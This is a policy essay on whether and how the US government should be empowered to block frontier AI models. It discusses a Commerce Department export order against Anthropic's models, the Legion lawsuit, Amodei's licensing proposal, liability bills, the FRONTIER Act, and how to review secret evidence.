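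Legion dropped the lawsuit in July, after Anthropic restored access and before any judge had ruled on whether using a model over the internet is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). "Without evidence" goes too far, since officials had the Amazon finding. Shutzer also co-wrote Spencer Fane's commentary on the settlement, so the commentary's criticism of the missing safeguards comes from lawyers who had a client in the dispute.

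Legion might have been able to continue its lawsuit. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a man sued over his place on the government's No Fly List, and officials then removed him. The Supreme Court held unanimously that his removal did not end the case, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls on Anthropic. But a small company has little reason to keep paying lawyers once it has its software back.

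An agency can restrict a model for a few weeks and withdraw the order before any judge examines it. Court review of short suspensions works only if the law sets deadlines in days.

### Three positions on a power to block models

Kessler has made the clearest official case for wide discretion. He told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models if they do not follow the path in the June executive order. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's insistence that the path is voluntary. He also said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

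The best argument for his position is that threats can be secret and fast. Officials may learn from a spy that a foreign group has gained access to a model, and they may have only days to act. If critics prefer a detailed statute, officials can reply that no testing company's report will contain this information. If critics prefer lawsuits, officials can reply that the risk of being sued in California does not deter a foreign intelligence service.

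Dario Amodei wants Congress to pass a law letting the government block AI models. He published his proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), on June 10, two days before the order against his company. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass Federal Aviation Administration tests. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would have to protect developers from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

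Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out options for such a law. An agency could act if a developer had skipped the required tests, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was too close to the company, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the tests found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. To prevent abuse, the law could bar the agency from relying on its own estimate of the risk and require it to ask a court to impose any penalty. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model before going to court, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

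OpenAI had published a weaker plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

Rozenshtein also wants Congress to act. He called Lutnick's letter "standardless", and he thinks a government that can switch models off needs "meaningful standards and a defined process". Supporters of a statute can answer Kessler that a temporary emergency order would let him act just as quickly. They can answer opponents of licensing that regulators ground unsafe aircraft before they crash because compensation afterward cannot undo the deaths.

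People who favour *liability without licensing* distrust both kinds of power. R Street warns that this administration or any later one could turn export controls on a company that becomes "inconvenient", and that foreign customers will look for other suppliers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau responded to the order by saying that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, could not understand why an administration loosening chip controls on China would bar close allies from Anthropic's models.

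R Street focuses on the order's flaws and says little about how to punish harm after it occurs. Two bills would make such punishment easier. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue developers and operators over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

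Supporters of liability can tell Kessler that his discretion has already been used most harshly against a company the administration disliked. They can tell Amodei that his protections against favouritism depend on the people who run the agency, whereas a court awards damages for harm that has happened. Licensing and liability can coexist, though. Trahan, for example, also co-wrote the main House bill that would give the government a blocking power.

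### The argument for a blocking statute

The case for a law like the one Amodei wants rests on six premises:

1. Some frontier models could help cause a catastrophe.
2. Developers will not always hold those models back.
3. Punishment after a catastrophe comes too late.
4. The government's existing powers are a poor fit.
5. Outside testers can identify the dangerous models well enough.
6. A law can prevent officials and large developers from abusing the new power.

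The evidence for the first premise is strongest for hacking, where British government testers have confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed. Amodei says only that biological dangers "may soon follow". The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Amodei of "ridiculous fear mongering", which is a reason to check Anthropic's claims but does not account for the results of tests done by others.

The second premise is easy to accept. Anthropic and OpenAI have both held models back, but a developer keeps the revenue from a release while other people suffer most of the harm. A single company can also release a dangerous model even if all the others hold theirs back.

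Whether punishment comes too late depends on the size of the harm. If an agent hacks a hospital, the developer can pay for the damage, so it has a reason to be careful. But a company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one. This supports letting the government block capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, while leaving ordinary harm to the courts.

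Export law is poorly suited to limiting frontier AI because it depends on nationality. The June order barred a French hospital from using Fable 5 but would have let an American terrorist use it.

The premise about outside testers is the weakest. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist" and that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Amodei also raises an objection associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. Limiting the tests to four dangers makes the evaluators' job easier because they do not have to work out what the economy gains from a model, but someone else then has to consider the people who need the model.

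Evaluators may also be too slow. Amazon's researchers found their jailbreak within days of the launch, so a report written before the launch could not have included it. If the law forbade the agency to act on its own assessment, officials facing a truly dangerous jailbreak would have to wait for a new evaluation. The law would need an exception for emergencies, and officials would be tempted to use it often.

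Any defence of the last premise has to answer the charge that large developers want licensing to keep rivals out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's essay would provoke this accusation, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made it, arguing that his fears "conveniently crush his competition". Trump has suggested the opposite, asking in September when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). These objections conflict, because strict rules can hardly protect companies from competition and also bankrupt them.

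Anthropic's proposal would exempt most small companies. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The rivals most at risk are those just above these thresholds. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.1% for one that earns $20 billion. The exemption leaves a gap, because a small company's model could be just as dangerous. Anthropic accepts that the law may later need a threshold based on what models can do. That would close the gap but cover more small companies, which would strengthen the charge that the law hurts rivals.

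A statute also restrains officials only if they have to follow its procedure. If the Commerce Department could still send a company an export letter whenever that procedure seemed slow, Congress would have added a new power without limiting the old one.

The argument therefore supports a narrow power to stop catastrophic releases, with emergency orders that expire. It gives much less support to requiring approval for every frontier model, because that would depend heavily on evaluators who mostly don't exist yet.

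### Bills in Congress

The House bill closest to this idea is the FRONTIER Act. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican who also signed the letter to Commerce, introduced it on July 23. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the government's auditors would report to Congress every year on whether those organisations were still independent of the AI industry.

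The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". According to PolicyRisk, a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, a final order would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable, and courts would have to handle cases quickly. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. Officials would have struggled to justify the Fable 5 suspension under the catastrophic-risk test, since weaker models could produce the known results of the jailbreak. But 45 days is two and a half times as long as that suspension, so court deadlines would matter a great deal.

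In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December 1 Trahan was rewriting the act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

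Senators are working on similar ideas. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators had a draft in September that would let Washington block unsafe models, make AI companies owe the public a duty of care and override state AI laws. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further and pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a new safety agency.

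No bill setting standards for restricting frontier models had become law by early December. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster and eleven to override a veto. Trump opposes regulation but has signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies.

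Some Republicans may support a power to halt catastrophically risky models. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, co-chairs the new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for such a power, which suggests that support extends beyond AI developers.

### Reviewing secret evidence

Officials can withhold evidence from the public and still share it with some people. The need for secrecy also doesn't explain most of their silence in June. Anthropic had a copy of the Amazon paper and had shown it to an outside expert, so officials could have named the jailbreak in their letter. They had a better reason not to discuss the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, since that suspicion may have been based on intelligence.

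In a case about export controls, the government can already give a judge classified information privately, without showing it to the other side. Federal judges do not need a security clearance to see it. But the judge then hears only the government's interpretation, and under the export regulations this procedure does not itself give anyone a right to court review.

British courts reduce the imbalance by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who argue for the excluded party in closed hearings. They can challenge the secret evidence, but after seeing it they generally cannot discuss the case with the person they represent. This is a serious drawback for an AI company, because its engineers may be the only people who would notice a technical mistake. A judge could partly make up for it by appointing a cleared specialist, perhaps from a federally funded research centre. Mingyan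 Liu of the Federation of American Scientists wants such centres to assess the NSA's standards.

American law also gives companies some protection. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, though the president could keep the classified evidence secret. Anthropic could argue that it had the same right. The government would reply that Ralls already owned the projects, while courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners.

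Inspectors general, who audit and investigate federal departments from within, can also examine classified files. They could find out whether Commerce had finished any technical analysis before Lutnick signed the letter, and whether officials had judged OpenAI's models the same way. They cannot overturn an order, and the president can dismiss them, as Trump did to about 17 in January 2025. They are most useful for reviewing a pattern of decisions after they are made.

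### Who should decide

Security agencies know the most about foreign hackers and have secure places to test models. But the NSA also uses these models, so it would sometimes decide whether others may have a tool it wants for itself. It also has little experience explaining its decisions to the public.

A civilian regulator can publish rules and hear from hospitals, software companies and other users. Liu proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An organisation that officials rejected could then see which criteria it had not met. But the Commerce Department's small testing centre would need more money and staff to support such a regulator.

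Civilian control does not guarantee impartiality either. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions about chip exports. They may find no such influence, but the case shows the risk of letting one politician make such decisions, as the FRONTIER Act would for emergency orders.

It would be better to divide the work. Security agencies would supply evidence about threats, a civilian regulator would apply published standards, and a court would review any order within days. This process would be slower than a letter from a cabinet secretary. In an emergency, officials could still stop a model immediately, but the order would expire unless the regulator and then the court agreed to continue it.
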